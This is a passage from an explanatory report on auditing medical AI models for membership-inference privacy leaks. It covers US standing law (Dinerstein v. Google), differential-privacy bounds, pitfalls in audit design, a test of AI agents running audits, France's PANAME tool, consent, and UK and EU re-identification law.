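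Researchers can also expose data by using other companies' models. In September 2025, PhysioNet warned in its *2025 News* (2025) that outside language model services must not store MIMIC data, and it strongly recommended running models locally.

### Dinerstein v. Google

NIH and PhysioNet can withdraw access from a researcher who breaks their terms. Patients have fewer options because HIPAA doesn't give them a right to sue. They have to rely on other laws, and in federal court they first have to show a real injury. The Seventh Circuit's *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023) shows how difficult that can be.

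Matt Dinerstein stayed twice at the University of Chicago's hospital in June 2015. In December 2016, the university agreed to give Google the records of all its adult patients from January 2010 to June 2016, to develop software together that would predict patients' medical needs. The university was to remove direct identifiers but keep the dates of care. Keeping those dates would have ruled out HIPAA's Safe Harbor method of de-identification, but HIPAA also allows a "limited data set" that includes dates if the recipient signs an agreement not to identify anyone, as Google did.

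Dinerstein sued both organisations on behalf of himself and other patients, saying he had never consented to the transfer. He also argued that Google could identify him by matching the dates with location data from his phone, which had Google apps on it during his stays.

A federal district judge dismissed the case in 2020, mostly because his claims did not fit Illinois law. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in July 2023 on a more basic ground, that he had no standing to bring the case in federal court. It rejected each injury he put forward:

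- **The transfer itself.** He did not allege that Google had identified him. The court found no precedent for treating the sharing of anonymised information as an invasion of privacy, and doubted that it could cause any injury.
- **The risk that Google would identify him later.** A claim for damages needs a harm that has already happened. A court order to prevent future harm needs a threat that is "certainly impending", and he had not alleged that Google had tried to identify him or intended to. Google's promise not to do so counted heavily against him.
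- **Money.** The hospital had not charged him a separate fee for confidentiality, Illinois law gives patients no property right in their records, and the university's gain was not his loss.
- **The broken contract.** Even if the university had broken its promises to him, the court held that a breach without further harm isn't enough. It acknowledged that another federal appeals court disagrees.

A patient who can show only a positive membership result is in a weaker position than Dinerstein was. The court accepted that his records were part of the project, which is what a membership test would have helped him prove, and he still lost. If a woman runs the test herself, the result may support her suspicion that a company used her mammogram, but she has not lost money and no stranger has learned anything about her.

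Her case would be stronger if someone else had used an attack against her. If an insurer raised her premium because an attack on a tumour model had revealed her cancer, she would have a financial loss, which courts readily accept as an injury. She would still have to find out about the attack, which the woman in Knolle's hypothetical case never does, and connect the loss to the organisation she was suing.

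If the model were public, she might also have a better argument than Dinerstein about future risk. The court relied on Google's promise not to identify anyone, and people who download a model may have made no such promise. The court also distinguished two earlier cases in which hackers had stolen shoppers' card details, because people steal card details to misuse them. A patient whose hospital records had been stolen, and whose data had helped train a public model for a stigmatised disease, could argue that the thieves had the means and a motive for an attack on her privacy. She would still need facts suggesting that such an attack was imminent, and a high attack AUC would not be evidence of that.

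The limits on standing apply to federal courts. The appeals court noted that several states, including Vermont and Connecticut, let patients sue over a breach of medical confidentiality, and that novel claims under state law belong in state courts. Illinois had not recognised such a claim when the court ruled. Even in a state that allows such claims, a patient would have to show that the hospital disclosed something confidential about her. The Dinerstein ruling did not decide whether a hospital does that by releasing a model from which a stranger could infer her participation.

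## What an audit can and cannot establish

A developer who calls its model anonymous under European law has to show that identification is unlikely, and a US expert has to certify that its risk is very small. Membership audits are better at detecting leakage than at ruling it out. If an attack finds 5% of the training patients while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other people, the model leaks at least that much, provided the test was fair. If the attack finds nobody, the auditor knows only that this attack failed, and someone with more reference models or a better method might still succeed.

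Differential privacy, unlike an audit, sets an upper limit on what any attack can achieve, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, but the developer has to train the model with it from the start.

### Lower and upper limits

In the pure form of differential privacy defined earlier, one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Let the outcome be that an attack flags Neil's X-ray. Its probability is the true-positive rate (TPR) if the model trained on the X-ray and the false-positive rate (FPR) if it didn't, so

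TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR

The same rule applies to the outcome that the attack does not flag the X-ray, which gives a second limit:

TPR ≤ 1 − (1 − FPR) / e^ε

The lower of the two applies. The table shows the result for an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Epsilon | Most members any attack can find | Highest chance that a flagged person is a member, if 1% of candidates are |
|---|---|---|
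| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 17% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 60% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 91% |

An epsilon of 1 keeps every attack close to guessing. At 8, the first formula gives 298%, which is no limit, and under the second an attacker could find nearly every member, so an epsilon of 8 gives no useful guarantee against the attacker in the table. It does still limit an attacker who needs a false-positive rate of one in a million to finding 0.3% of members, and the model may leak much less than the formulas allow.

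Most developers use a slightly weaker version of differential privacy, which adds a small number, δ, to the first limit. If δ is one in 100,000, the limit for an epsilon of 1 rises only from 0.272% to 0.273%.

Turning the first formula round gives a lower limit on epsilon from an attack that worked:

ε ≥ ln(TPR / FPR)

A true-positive rate of 5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives a ratio of 50, so epsilon is at least about 3.9. The first formula must hold for every record, so it must also hold for the average over records. If the average exceeds the limit for some epsilon, at least one record leaks more than that epsilon allows. Individual records can leak much more than the average suggests. An attacker could detect the X-ray in the earlier worked example 28% of the time at the same false-positive rate, which implies an epsilon of at least 5.6.

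These calculations treat the measured rates as exact. Suppose the 5% and 0.1% came from flagging 50 of 1,000 members and one of 1,000 non-members. To be 95% sure, the auditor must allow for a true-positive rate as low as 3.7% and a false-positive rate as high as 0.56%, and so can conclude only that epsilon is at least 1.9. That is still enough to disprove a company's claim of an epsilon of 1, which makes audits a useful check on whether developers implemented differential privacy correctly.

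### Why a limit for each record does not protect each patient

The company's claim could still be true if its epsilon of 1 applies to each image rather than each patient. Suppose each patient in the audit had four images. Removing one patient's images would then change the dataset four times. Each change can multiply the probability of being flagged by up to e, so together they can multiply it by up to e⁴, or about 55. An attacker could then correctly flag up to 5.5% of these patients at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even if the company had kept its promise.

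With eight images, the limit reaches 99.97%, the same as for a single record at an epsilon of 8. Women in the dataset that Knolle and colleagues audited had an average of about 18 mammograms each. For a woman with that many, a patient-level epsilon of 1 would require a record-level epsilon of about 0.06. The developer could instead treat all of a woman's images as one unit and cap their combined effect on the model.

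Multiplying epsilon by the number of images a patient contributed gives a worst-case figure, and real leakage may grow more slowly. But patients cannot tell what protection they are guaranteed unless the developer states whether epsilon applies to each image or to each patient.

### How an audit can produce a reassuring number

An auditor who scores images one at a time will usually find less leakage than an attacker could, because an attacker can combine weak evidence from all of a patient's images. If an attack has an AUC of 0.60 on single images, and each patient has 18 images with independent errors in their scores, summing each patient's scores raises the AUC to 0.86. Images of the same person resemble each other, so the real gain would be smaller.

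Splitting the data by image instead of by patient can lower the AUC further, as Knolle and colleagues found in their early experiments. A company could truthfully report such a test as an audit of 300,000 images that found an AUC close to 0.5.

An attack usually looks stronger than it is when members and non-members come from different sources, as probably happened in the heart-recording study by Wang and colleagues. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, describe the same problem in tests of language models. Several teams reported AUCs of about 0.8 using text from after the model's cutoff date as non-members, but such attacks often barely beat guessing in controlled tests.

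A mismatch between members and non-members can also hide a leak. If the members are intensive-care patients with scans that are hard to read, and the non-members are healthy people from a screening programme, the model may be more confident about the non-members. The attack's AUC would then fall towards 0.5 or below it. A company selling a privacy fix could exaggerate its effect by using newer records as non-members in the test before the fix and a proper random split in the test afterwards.

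Using a weak attack is probably the easiest way to get a low attack success rate. An auditor can apply one threshold to every record, or train the reference models on a population and with a procedure different from the target model's. They can also test only the predicted diagnoses, even though the developer plans to publish the model's weights. A careless auditor may do this because simple attacks are quicker to run, while a self-interested one can report that "membership inference failed" without specifying the attack.

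The auditor can also choose the operating point, meaning the false-positive rate at which to report the attack's success. Hayes and colleagues trained a model on the same text twice and attacked it after each pass. The AUC rose from 0.628 to 0.744, but at very low false-positive rates the attack found slightly fewer members after the second pass. A developer could truthfully call either version more private by choosing the measure on which it does better. Fixing the operating point before running the attack prevents this. An auditor who wants to report a lower limit on leakage also has to choose the threshold on one group of records and measure leakage on another, or luck will inflate the result.

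A bug in the attack code can produce an AUC of 0.5, which is also the best possible result for privacy. An auditor can rule this out with a positive control, a model known to leak, such as the deliberately overfitted one in the canary audit of a health-record model. But a leak that large is easy to find. A more informative control would be to plant some canaries once, some three times and some ten times, and report the smallest leak detected, though an auditor who wants a low number has no reason to do this.

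Small samples can also make an attack's false-positive rate look lower than it is. If an attack flags none of 1,000 non-members, its true false-positive rate could still be about 0.3%, because an attack with that rate would flag nobody in about one test in 20. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 non-members with no false positives, and supporting a claim of at most one in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

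An audit can also miss highly exposed patients by testing too few members. If one patient in 1,000 is highly exposed, an audit of 200 members has an 82% chance of including none of them. A small hospital can't find more patients, but it can test all the patients it has with the random-halves design that Knolle and colleagues used.

### The cost of auditing foundation models

Knolle and colleagues could train 200 models per dataset because their models were small. If one foundation model took two weeks to pretrain on a large computing cluster, training 128 copies one after another would take almost five years. Researchers who audit large models have therefore mostly used weaker attacks, and it was unclear whether these attacks failed because they were weak or because the models leaked little.

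Hayes and colleagues tested membership inference on language models by pretraining more than 4,000 of them, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. The training text came from C4, a public collection of web pages, and the largest training sets held 50 million documents. Each likelihood-ratio attack used 128 reference models trained on random halves of a pool of documents. The researchers trained the models as developers typically do, with one pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size.

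The attack clearly did better than random guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model. More reference models would not have helped much, since doubling them from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. Of the 1,000 documents the attack scored as most likely to be in one model's training set, 713 were. Half the documents in the pool were members, so a score that high multiplied the odds of membership by about 2.5. If only 1% of the pool had been members, about 2.5% of the documents with such scores would have been members.

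These low figures may not carry over to medical models. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model for ten passes over the same documents, the attack's AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797. Hospitals usually have thousands of patients rather than millions of documents, and often train on the same records many times.

Individual results were unstable, as in the repeated runs by Jebreel and Sánchez. Changing the order of the training documents could change whether the attack flagged a given document, and those used late in training were easier to detect.

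Hayes and colleagues also tried to extract the 713 documents they had correctly flagged as training data. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 queries to have a 90% chance of extraction. This supports the CNIL's advice to test for several kinds of leak.

They suggest that their results give an upper bound on what attacks that use less compute could achieve in this setting. This is a reasonable practical estimate, but unlike differential privacy, it offers no guarantee, because a later method might use more of a model's response than the likelihood-ratio attack does.

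Auditors who can't afford reference copies have several alternatives, and each gives up something:

| Cheaper method | What the auditor gives up |
|---|---|
| One threshold for all records, with no reference models | The ability to tell memorised records from easy ones |
| One or two reference models | Much of the certainty about any particular patient |
| Attacking a smaller version of the model | Assurance that the result holds at full size |
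| Planting random canaries before training | Direct evidence about real patients |
| Retraining only the last stage, such as a small classifier on top of an encoder | Any leak from the encoder's own pretraining |
| Using generated records as non-members | Assurance that the attack detects membership and not artificial data |

The third row is riskier than it looks. Hayes and colleagues found an AUC of 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters, 0.547 for one with 489 million, and 0.654 for one with 604 million. They had expected leakage to stay roughly level because they increased the training data in step with model size. A developer who tested several small versions could publish only the result showing the least leakage.

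The last row describes the method in *PANORAMIA* (Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues, 2024), for which the auditor needs only the finished model and part of its training data, and does not have to change or repeat the training. A hospital that has trained a model jointly with others, an example in the slides by Kazmi and colleagues, could therefore test its own patients' records without seeing anyone else's. The attack has to tell real records from generated ones, and it might do so without using the model. The auditor therefore has to measure how well a classifier with no access to the model separates them, and count only the improvement over that as leakage.

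### AI agents as auditors

An audit takes expert time as well as computing power for reference models. In June 2026, Eniolade tested whether AI agents could replace some of that expert time, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Each agent was asked to audit six small clinical models. Three classified breast tumours, using a dataset of 569 samples, and three predicted deaths in intensive care from eight features such as heart rate and age.

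An agent received the model, the patient data and written instructions with pseudocode for four tests. One was a membership attack with four shadow models. The others measured whether small changes to a patient's data could cause wrong predictions and whether the model's probabilities were accurate. The agent had to write and run the code in at most 40 steps and combine the results into a score out of 100. Eniolade counted a run as successful if its results were close enough to those of his own reference solution.

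Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each succeeded in all 18 of their runs, and GPT-4o succeeded in 11 of 18. The 54 runs cost about $47 in fees, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took roughly 25 minutes to audit all six models. Stronger agents have come out since.

This is good evidence that programming a known attack now takes little effort, and it gives some support to the EDPB's expectation that agents will lower the cost of attacks. It doesn't show that the other parts of an attack are getting easier. The agents followed instructions for a known attack and did not have to choose or invent one, and the models were simple enough that shadow models needed little computing power. The agents also started with the patient data, which an outsider would have to obtain. An auditor of a foundation model would still have to pay for retraining.

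The agents' audit also had several of the weaknesses described above. It measured average accuracy on at most 200 members and 200 non-members. Suppose an attack identified five of the 200 members with certainty and flagged nobody else. It would be right about 205 of the 400 people, and Eniolade's formula would give the model 0.975 out of 1 for resisting membership inference. All six models scored at least 0.965 on his reference solution.

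Membership inference also counts for only a quarter of the total score. A model that revealed all its training patients could still score 75 out of 100, which Eniolade's scale rates as "conditional" rather than "not recommended". Cheap agents would make both weak and strong audits easier to run, so how an audit is specified matters more than who carries it out.

The repeated runs were less independent than they seem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got identical scores each time partly because it always used the random seed 42, as Eniolade had.

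### PANAME and the missing pass mark

France has tried to solve the problem of expertise with shared software. The CNIL started PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models) in June 2025 with three partners. PEReN, a government unit specialising in digital regulation, was mainly responsible for writing the software. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, contributed its knowledge of attacks, and a research project led by the computer science institute Inria provided scientific direction. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) gives the reasons for the project: the research is scattered, experimental code takes a lot of work to use in a company, and there was no common standard for coding the tests.

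The partners looked for volunteer testers in early 2026. The CNIL asked applicants, on the form in its *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), whether they could supply shadow models alongside the model they wanted to test and, if not, whether the main obstacle was computing power, code or software. The CNIL evidently knew that many organisations might be unable to run the strongest attacks.

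CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI released the first version of PANAME as open-source software on 7 December 2026, according to Lausson (2026), in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*. About thirty companies had tested it, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. It can run membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction attacks, with or without access to a model's internal values. An audit with PANAME has five steps: connecting to the model, preparing the data, running the attacks, calculating risk measures and writing a report. It works with both classifiers and language models, so a hospital could in principle use it on a diagnostic model and a note-writing one.

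The partners warn that a negative result cannot definitively rule out a leak. They plan a scientific challenge soon and a practical workshop in early 2027.

Common code should reduce programming errors and make results from different developers easier to compare. But each developer still chooses the members and non-members, the unit and the attacks, so a developer could run PANAME exactly as designed and still get a misleadingly low figure.

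The CNIL, the EDPB, the ICO and HHS have not set a numerical pass mark for membership tests, so an audit also leaves open what figure would be low enough. The "insignificant" likelihood that the EDPB asks for does not mean zero risk. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026), a likelihood may count as insignificant if identifying someone would take disproportionate time, cost or effort.

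A fixed pass mark would stop developers from deciding after an audit which result counts as safe, but it would be easy to set badly. A maximum AUC would pass a model that exposes ten patients in 1,000, and a single limit for all models would hold a chest X-ray classifier to the same standard as a model trained only on people with HIV. A useful pass mark would probably have to use the patient as the unit of analysis, specify a false-positive rate and a minimum sample size, and be stricter where membership reveals a diagnosis.

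### What a credible audit report should state

Until a regulator sets such a rule, readers of an audit have to judge the design for themselves. For that, they need to know:

- which version of the model the auditor tested, who paid for the audit, and what access the simulated attacker had;
- whether the figures describe records or patients, and whether all of a patient's records stayed on the same side of the split;
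- where the non-members came from, and how the auditor checked that they differ from the members only in membership;
- which attacks the auditor ran, with how many reference models, and which obvious attacks they left out;
- the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate fixed in advance, with the raw counts and confidence intervals, and not only an AUC;
- how many patients were highly exposed, and which groups they came from;
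- the smallest leak that the test detected in a positive control;
- the epsilon, δ and protected unit, if the developer used differential privacy.

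## Who bears the risk and who may run the test

Even a detailed audit report can leave a hospital with a hard choice. Suppose the model is accurate, but an attacker could almost always tell that 40 patients' records were in its training data. The hospital could remove those records and retrain the model, use differential privacy, or limit who can use the model, and each option would place the burden on different people.

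### Removing unusual patients

The CNIL suggests looking for rare or outlying records before training, then removing them or merging them into broader categories. Merging suits tabular data, as in the lung cancer example described earlier, where a developer could combine areas with few patients so that no one stands out by location. Scans can't be merged this way, so a developer following the advice would have to remove the rare or outlying ones.

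Removing patients' data from the training set fully protects them, but later patients who resemble them may get a worse model. In the mammography audit by Knolle and colleagues, suspicious findings appeared nearly 13 times as often as expected among the most vulnerable 1% of images. Deleting that 1% would remove about 13% of all suspicious images, and could discard many of the cases most needed to train a cancer detector. It would also override the wishes of people with rare diseases who gave their data so that doctors could diagnose others sooner.

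Deletion may not solve the privacy problem. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini and colleagues removed the most vulnerable records from a training set and found that records that had seemed safe became vulnerable. A hospital would have to repeat the audit after each round of removals and might always find more vulnerable patients.

Shorter training can sometimes reduce the risk with little loss of diagnostic accuracy. Askari and Golnari trained the same chest X-ray classifier on RAD-DINO embeddings for five passes over the data instead of 30. The attack AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.694, and the share of patients scoring 0.9 or more fell from 59.3% to 2.9%. Diagnostic AUC stayed at 0.770. With a different encoder and dataset, shorter training lowered diagnostic AUC by about 0.02. A hospital should probably try this before deleting any patient's data, though 2.9% of the 10,500 audited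 patients is still about 300 people.

Askari and Golnari also tested whether one remedy could improve both fairness and privacy. They erased most of the information about age, race and sex that a simple linear model could read from the embeddings. Before erasure, one classifier wrongly labeled sick patients under 40 as healthy 16.7 percentage points more often than sick patients in the largest age group. Erasure cut that gap to 5.4 points but left the attack AUC almost unchanged. Patients whose embeddings encoded their demographics more strongly also did not tend to be more exposed. The patients most at risk tended to have many findings, rare findings or unusual images. A hospital therefore has to audit fairness and privacy separately.

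### What differential privacy costs small groups

Differential privacy keeps every patient in the training set, but it can weaken what the model learns from small groups. In an invented example, training caps each patient's influence on one update at 1 unit and adds noise with a typical size of 50 units. A pattern shared by 1,000 patients can move the model by up to 1,000 units, 20 times the noise. A pattern shared by ten patients can move it by at most 10 units, a fifth of the noise, so the model may never learn it well.

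*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports that, on synthetic and real data, smaller subgroups leaked more. Differential privacy reduced the leak but could severely lower accuracy for under-represented groups. The groups that would benefit most from the protection may therefore also lose the most accuracy.

Medical evidence is more limited and more mixed. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025, of which only five examined fairness. One of the five, a 2024 study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, found that diagnostic AUC on chest X-rays fell from 0.897 to 0.874 at an epsilon of 7.9 and to 0.840 at 0.5. The loss was largest for complex or rare conditions and did not track the size of demographic groups. At moderate epsilons, some under-represented groups did better. In a study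 of recorded speech, accuracy fell from 99% to 88% at an epsilon of 0.9, and some age groups lost much more than others.

Also in 2024, Ziller and colleagues argued that differential privacy with a very large epsilon can stop attackers from reconstructing medical images while barely reducing the model's accuracy. Such a large epsilon doesn't guarantee protection against membership inference, because even an epsilon of 8 allows an attack to find nearly every member at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

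Newer work shows that much of the accuracy lost under differential privacy depends on the network's starting weights. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) used 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. They fine-tuned the same network from different starting weights, with and without differential privacy. The table shows diagnostic AUC, averaged over the five datasets.

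| Starting point | No privacy | Epsilon up to 9 | Epsilon up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on labelled chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.830 | 0.821 |
| The same, but pretrained with differential privacy | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.772 |
| Pretrained on unlabelled photographs | 0.857 | 0.754 | 0.732 |
| Pretrained on labelled photographs | 0.846 | 0.726 | 0.668 |

With the best starting weights, training at an epsilon of 9 lowered the AUC by 0.041, and tightening epsilon to 1 lowered it by only another 0.009. A developer who accepts the first loss therefore has little reason to stop at the weaker privacy guarantee. The starting weights mattered most for the smallest dataset, which had 12,000 training images. On that dataset, the strictest setting cut the AUC from 0.885 to 0.594 for the network pretrained on labelled photographs. The network pretrained on chest X-rays fell only from 0.943 to 0.905,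 which is encouraging for small hospitals.

The best starting point also gave the best results for the worst-performing sex or age subgroup. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did not compare racial groups in that analysis. The five findings they predicted were common enough to appear in every dataset, so the result gives little reassurance about rare diseases. The privacy guarantee applies to each X-ray rather than each patient, so a patient with several X-rays has weaker protection.

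The developers pretrained the network in the first row on 153,255 X-rays from the MIMIC collection without any privacy guarantee. Protecting the later patients reduced performance only slightly because the earlier patients had no protection. Extending the guarantee to the earlier patients lowered the AUC at the strictest setting from 0.821 to 0.772. If a developer reports only the epsilon for the last stage of training, that figure does not cover the earlier patients.

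### What restricted access gives up

Limiting who can use a model is a way to protect privacy without deleting records or adding noise. Knolle and colleagues recommend strict access controls, verifiable protection such as differential privacy, or both. But if a hospital keeps a model to itself, clinics with few specialists can't use it, and those are the places where medical AI might help most. Outside researchers also can't check whether the model misses disease in a particular group or leaks patient information.

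Restricting access to a model doesn't remove the leak. The attack by Knolle and colleagues needs only one prediction for each target, so an employee at a partner hospital could run it while appearing to use the model normally. The CNIL accepts that limited access can lower the likelihood of identification but warns that this doesn't automatically make the likelihood insignificant. As with NIH's genomic tables, restriction is probably worth the lost access only where membership itself is sensitive.

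### What to tell patients in advance

Whichever option a hospital chooses, some risk usually remains, and patients may want to know about it before deciding whether to take part. In *AI and GDPR*, the regulator CNIL says developers must inform people when a model trained on their personal data may have memorised some of it, but can adapt how they do so to the risk and to practical constraints. According to National Law Review, CNIL also advises developers, as good practice, to describe the risk that someone could extract data from the model.

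A notice about data extraction doesn't necessarily cover the risk that a model reveals who was in the study. A patient who reads that nobody can recover her scan may reasonably conclude that nobody can learn she took part.

The main argument against mentioning membership inference in consent forms is that the forms are already long, and a rare, technical risk may frighten people more than the danger warrants. Knolle and colleagues worry about a vicious circle in which minority groups trust medical AI less, contribute less data and then receive worse models. Knolle told Physics World that failing to adopt protection could itself undermine patients' confidence. A hospital that hid a known risk to help recruitment would probably lose more trust when patients found out.

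A consent form could briefly state that someone who already has a copy of the patient's scan might be able to work out that the hospital used it to train a model. If everyone in the study has the same disease, the form should add that finding this out would also reveal the diagnosis. US rules on research consent already require researchers to describe reasonably foreseeable risks, and it is hard to call this risk unforeseeable when such attacks have been published.

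Patients should also be told the limits of withdrawal. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, the regulator CNIL expects people to be told beforehand if developers won't be able to erase data stored in the model. It also notes that a developer who can't identify patients doesn't have to keep the training data just to answer their requests. A patient can supply extra information, such as an image, to help the developer find her data. But if the developer has deleted the training data, it has nothing to search, and nobody can run a full membership audit.

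### When an audit finds highly exposed patients

A hospital that discovers the 40 exposed patients after training could tell each of them. Ethicists consider a similar question when researchers notice a possible tumour on a scan taken for another purpose and must decide whether to tell the person. They usually ask whether the finding is reliable and serious, and whether the person can do anything about it.

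A patient-level score meets the first test fairly well if the auditor trained many models. How serious the risk is depends mainly on what membership reveals. The third test is the hardest to meet, because a patient can't change her old X-ray or recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A patient who learned that she was in an exposed group in an HIV model could at least watch for unexplained decisions by an insurer, but for a general chest X-ray model, being told would mostly cause worry.

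Telling patients also requires the hospital to match codes to names, which creates a list of the people an attacker would most want to target. A developer with only coded records would have to send the codes back to the hospital for matching.

If the model is still unreleased, the hospital would do better to reduce the leak for everyone than to warn or drop the 40 patients. It could shorten training or use a smaller classifier, audit again, and turn to differential privacy if some patients remain highly exposed and membership would reveal something sensitive. This spreads the burden across all patients instead of placing it on those with unusual bodies. If the model is already public, retraining can't undo the exposure. The hospital should withdraw the version it controls, warn known users and consider individual notices where membership reveals a diagnosis. The duty to inform people directly,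 as the CNIL describes it, applies when a data breach creates a high risk, and a hospital's own audit doesn't by itself show that an attacker has caused a breach.

### Whether a waiver of consent survives

Many hospitals train models on old records without asking each patient. In the US, an ethics board can waive consent under the Common Rule, the federal regulations that protect research participants. The board must find that the research poses no more than minimal risk, meaning that any harm is no more likely or severe than in daily life or routine examinations. It must also find that researchers couldn't practicably do the work without the waiver, and that the waiver won't adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.

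The first condition can still be met when 40 patients are detectable, because the risk to them depends on whether someone who has their records would attack the model and what that person would learn. Patients exposed by a model trained only on people with HIV could lose a job or a relationship, so the case for a waiver is much weaker than for a model trained on general hospital patients.

The definition leaves open whether a board should consider the average participant or the most exposed one. A board that considered only the average would repeat the mistake that Knolle and colleagues criticise in privacy audits. A board also has to decide before the model exists, when nobody can measure how much it leaks. A sensible board could approve the training under a waiver but require a patient-level audit before the hospital releases the model.

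Research generally falls outside the Common Rule if it uses only data from which the researchers can't readily identify anyone. A model trained on de-identified records may therefore be released without any ethics board considering whether it reveals whose records it was trained on.

### The sensitive list behind every audit

The audit also puts patients' privacy at risk. To measure how well an attack works, the auditor has to know whose records were in the training data. If the model was trained on cancer patients, a list of their names reveals who has cancer. Adding each person's vulnerability score makes the list even more useful to an attacker.

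An auditor rarely needs patients' names. The developer can label the records with codes inside its own secure system, run the auditor's software there and send out only the results. Before the audit, the developer can also send a cryptographic hash of the list of which records were used in training. The hash is a short string that changes if anyone edits the file, so an inspector can later check whether the developer altered the list after seeing the auditor's guesses. This doesn't prove that the list was accurate to begin with, so the inspector also has to compare it with the training logs.

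Data-use agreements are another obstacle. PhysioNet's licence, for example, forbids users to try to identify anyone in the data. An audit appears to comply with this ban if the researcher trains a model on coded records and tests which codes were in its training set, because this identifies nobody. It is less clear whether the researcher may bring in a named patient's records from elsewhere. Agreements could remove the doubt by expressly permitting audits that keep records coded.

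### The UK offence and its defences

In the UK, section 171 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. Data counts as de-identified if nobody can attribute it to a specific person "without more". A separate offence covers using data that someone has unlawfully re-identified.

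The offence clearly covers a researcher who gets a model to reproduce a nameless clinical note and works out whose it is, unless a defence applies. It applies less clearly to membership inference. An insurer that tests a named applicant's scan has learned a new fact about that person, and a prosecutor could argue that it has attributed part of the model's de-identified data to them. The insurer could reply that it already knew whose scan it was and never put a name to a nameless record.

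The Act offers several defences, which the accused must prove. One is that re-identification was justified in the public interest. Another is that the accused reasonably believed they were the patient concerned or had the patient's consent. A woman who tests a model with her own mammogram should therefore be safe from prosecution under this section. A further defence covers people who act with a view to publishing academic or journalistic work and reasonably believe that re-identification was justified in the public interest.

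The government added protection for testers after the bill first appeared. As The Register's *UK Data Protection Bill lands* (2017) reported, the original proposal carried an unlimited fine and made no specific exemption for security researchers. Section 172 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* now protects testers who meet all of these conditions:

- They acted to test how effective the de-identification was.
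- They did not intend to cause or threaten damage or distress.
- They reasonably believed that re-identifying the data was justified in the public interest.
- They notified the Information Commissioner or the responsible organisation without undue delay, and where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the re-identification.

Under the exception for testing de-identification, a tester doesn't need permission in advance. But the exception fits membership audits poorly, because removing names does little to hide whether someone took part. An auditor might have to argue that measuring participation leakage counts as testing de-identification, or rely on the public-interest or academic defence. The tester is also allowed to notify only the organisation, so the regulator might never hear about a serious leak.

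### Researchers as data controllers

In the EU, a researcher can face duties under the GDPR as well as national criminal law. *Re-identification attacks and data protection law* (Lauradoux, Curelariu and Lodie, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which Alice publishes a dataset she believes to be anonymous and Eve then identifies people in it. Eve's success turns the data back into personal data. Because she chose the purpose and method, she becomes a data controller and needs a legal basis for what she did.

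A researcher who runs the attack can't use consent as her legal basis, because she doesn't know who the people are until she has identified them. Lauradoux and colleagues say that legitimate interest is available only to private bodies, so a researcher at a public university would have to rely on a task in the public interest. It is unclear whether a general law on public research is enough, or whether the law has to authorise such attacks specifically. She may not have to inform people in advance if that is impossible. But without a valid legal basis, she could face criminal penalties. In France, collecting personal data by unlawful means carries up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine.

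A membership auditor usually starts with real patients' records, and so may be a data controller from the beginning, even if the attack fails. Using health data also requires an exception to the ban on processing sensitive data. The auditor could get consent by recruiting patients who agree to have their own scans tested, but volunteers may not include the unusual patients who matter most.

Lauradoux and colleagues ask data protection authorities to publish clear rules for researchers. The request is reasonable because legal uncertainty is likely to deter careful academics but won't stop criminals from attacking models.

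### Who should run the audit

A developer's own staff have the training data, the membership list and the computing setup, so they can run the test without sharing much with anyone. They also have a reason to choose a weak attack and no obligation to publish an embarrassing result. The CNIL's approach relies on developers to run tests and keep documents that a regulator can inspect, which works only if the regulator has the skill to notice a badly designed test.

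A regulator could run the attack itself and demand the membership list, but it would need expert staff and enough computing power for many reference models. Independent researchers can choose methods the developer would avoid and compare several companies' models. Knolle and colleagues could attack two open models for chest X-rays because they had access to the models and to suitable patient data. They could not have done this with a model that a company kept private.

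For most hospitals, the practical arrangement is to run an internal audit with a design fixed in advance, then have an outside group repeat it in the developer's secure system. Regulators could save their own tests for models where membership reveals a diagnosis, or where the internal and outside results disagree. Contracts should let the outside group publish unfavourable results, since it isn't independent if the developer can suppress them.

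### How much to publish

Lauradoux and colleagues advise researchers who re-identify data to contact a data protection authority and never to release the re-identified data. Membership auditors also need to be careful with coded results, which can still help an attacker. If an auditor publishes the score of every image in a public collection, anyone who later obtains a patient's image can look up whether an attack on that patient is likely to work.

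Group results can expose people too. A report that the highest score belonged to a 92-year-old man with a rare bone tumour might let his neighbours recognise him. Auditors should combine small categories and keep patient-level scores in a controlled archive, where other researchers can check them. They can still publish the attack method, the error rates and the number of highly exposed patients.

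Deciding when to publish is harder. Security researchers often give a company time to repair a flaw before they announce it, and a hospital can use that time to withdraw a model from its own service or limit its outputs. But if the weights are already public, a long delay does not protect anyone from copies already downloaded, and other hospitals keep using the model without knowing about the leak. The auditor could warn the developer and the regulator immediately and publish the overall finding soon afterwards, without details that would point to particular patients.
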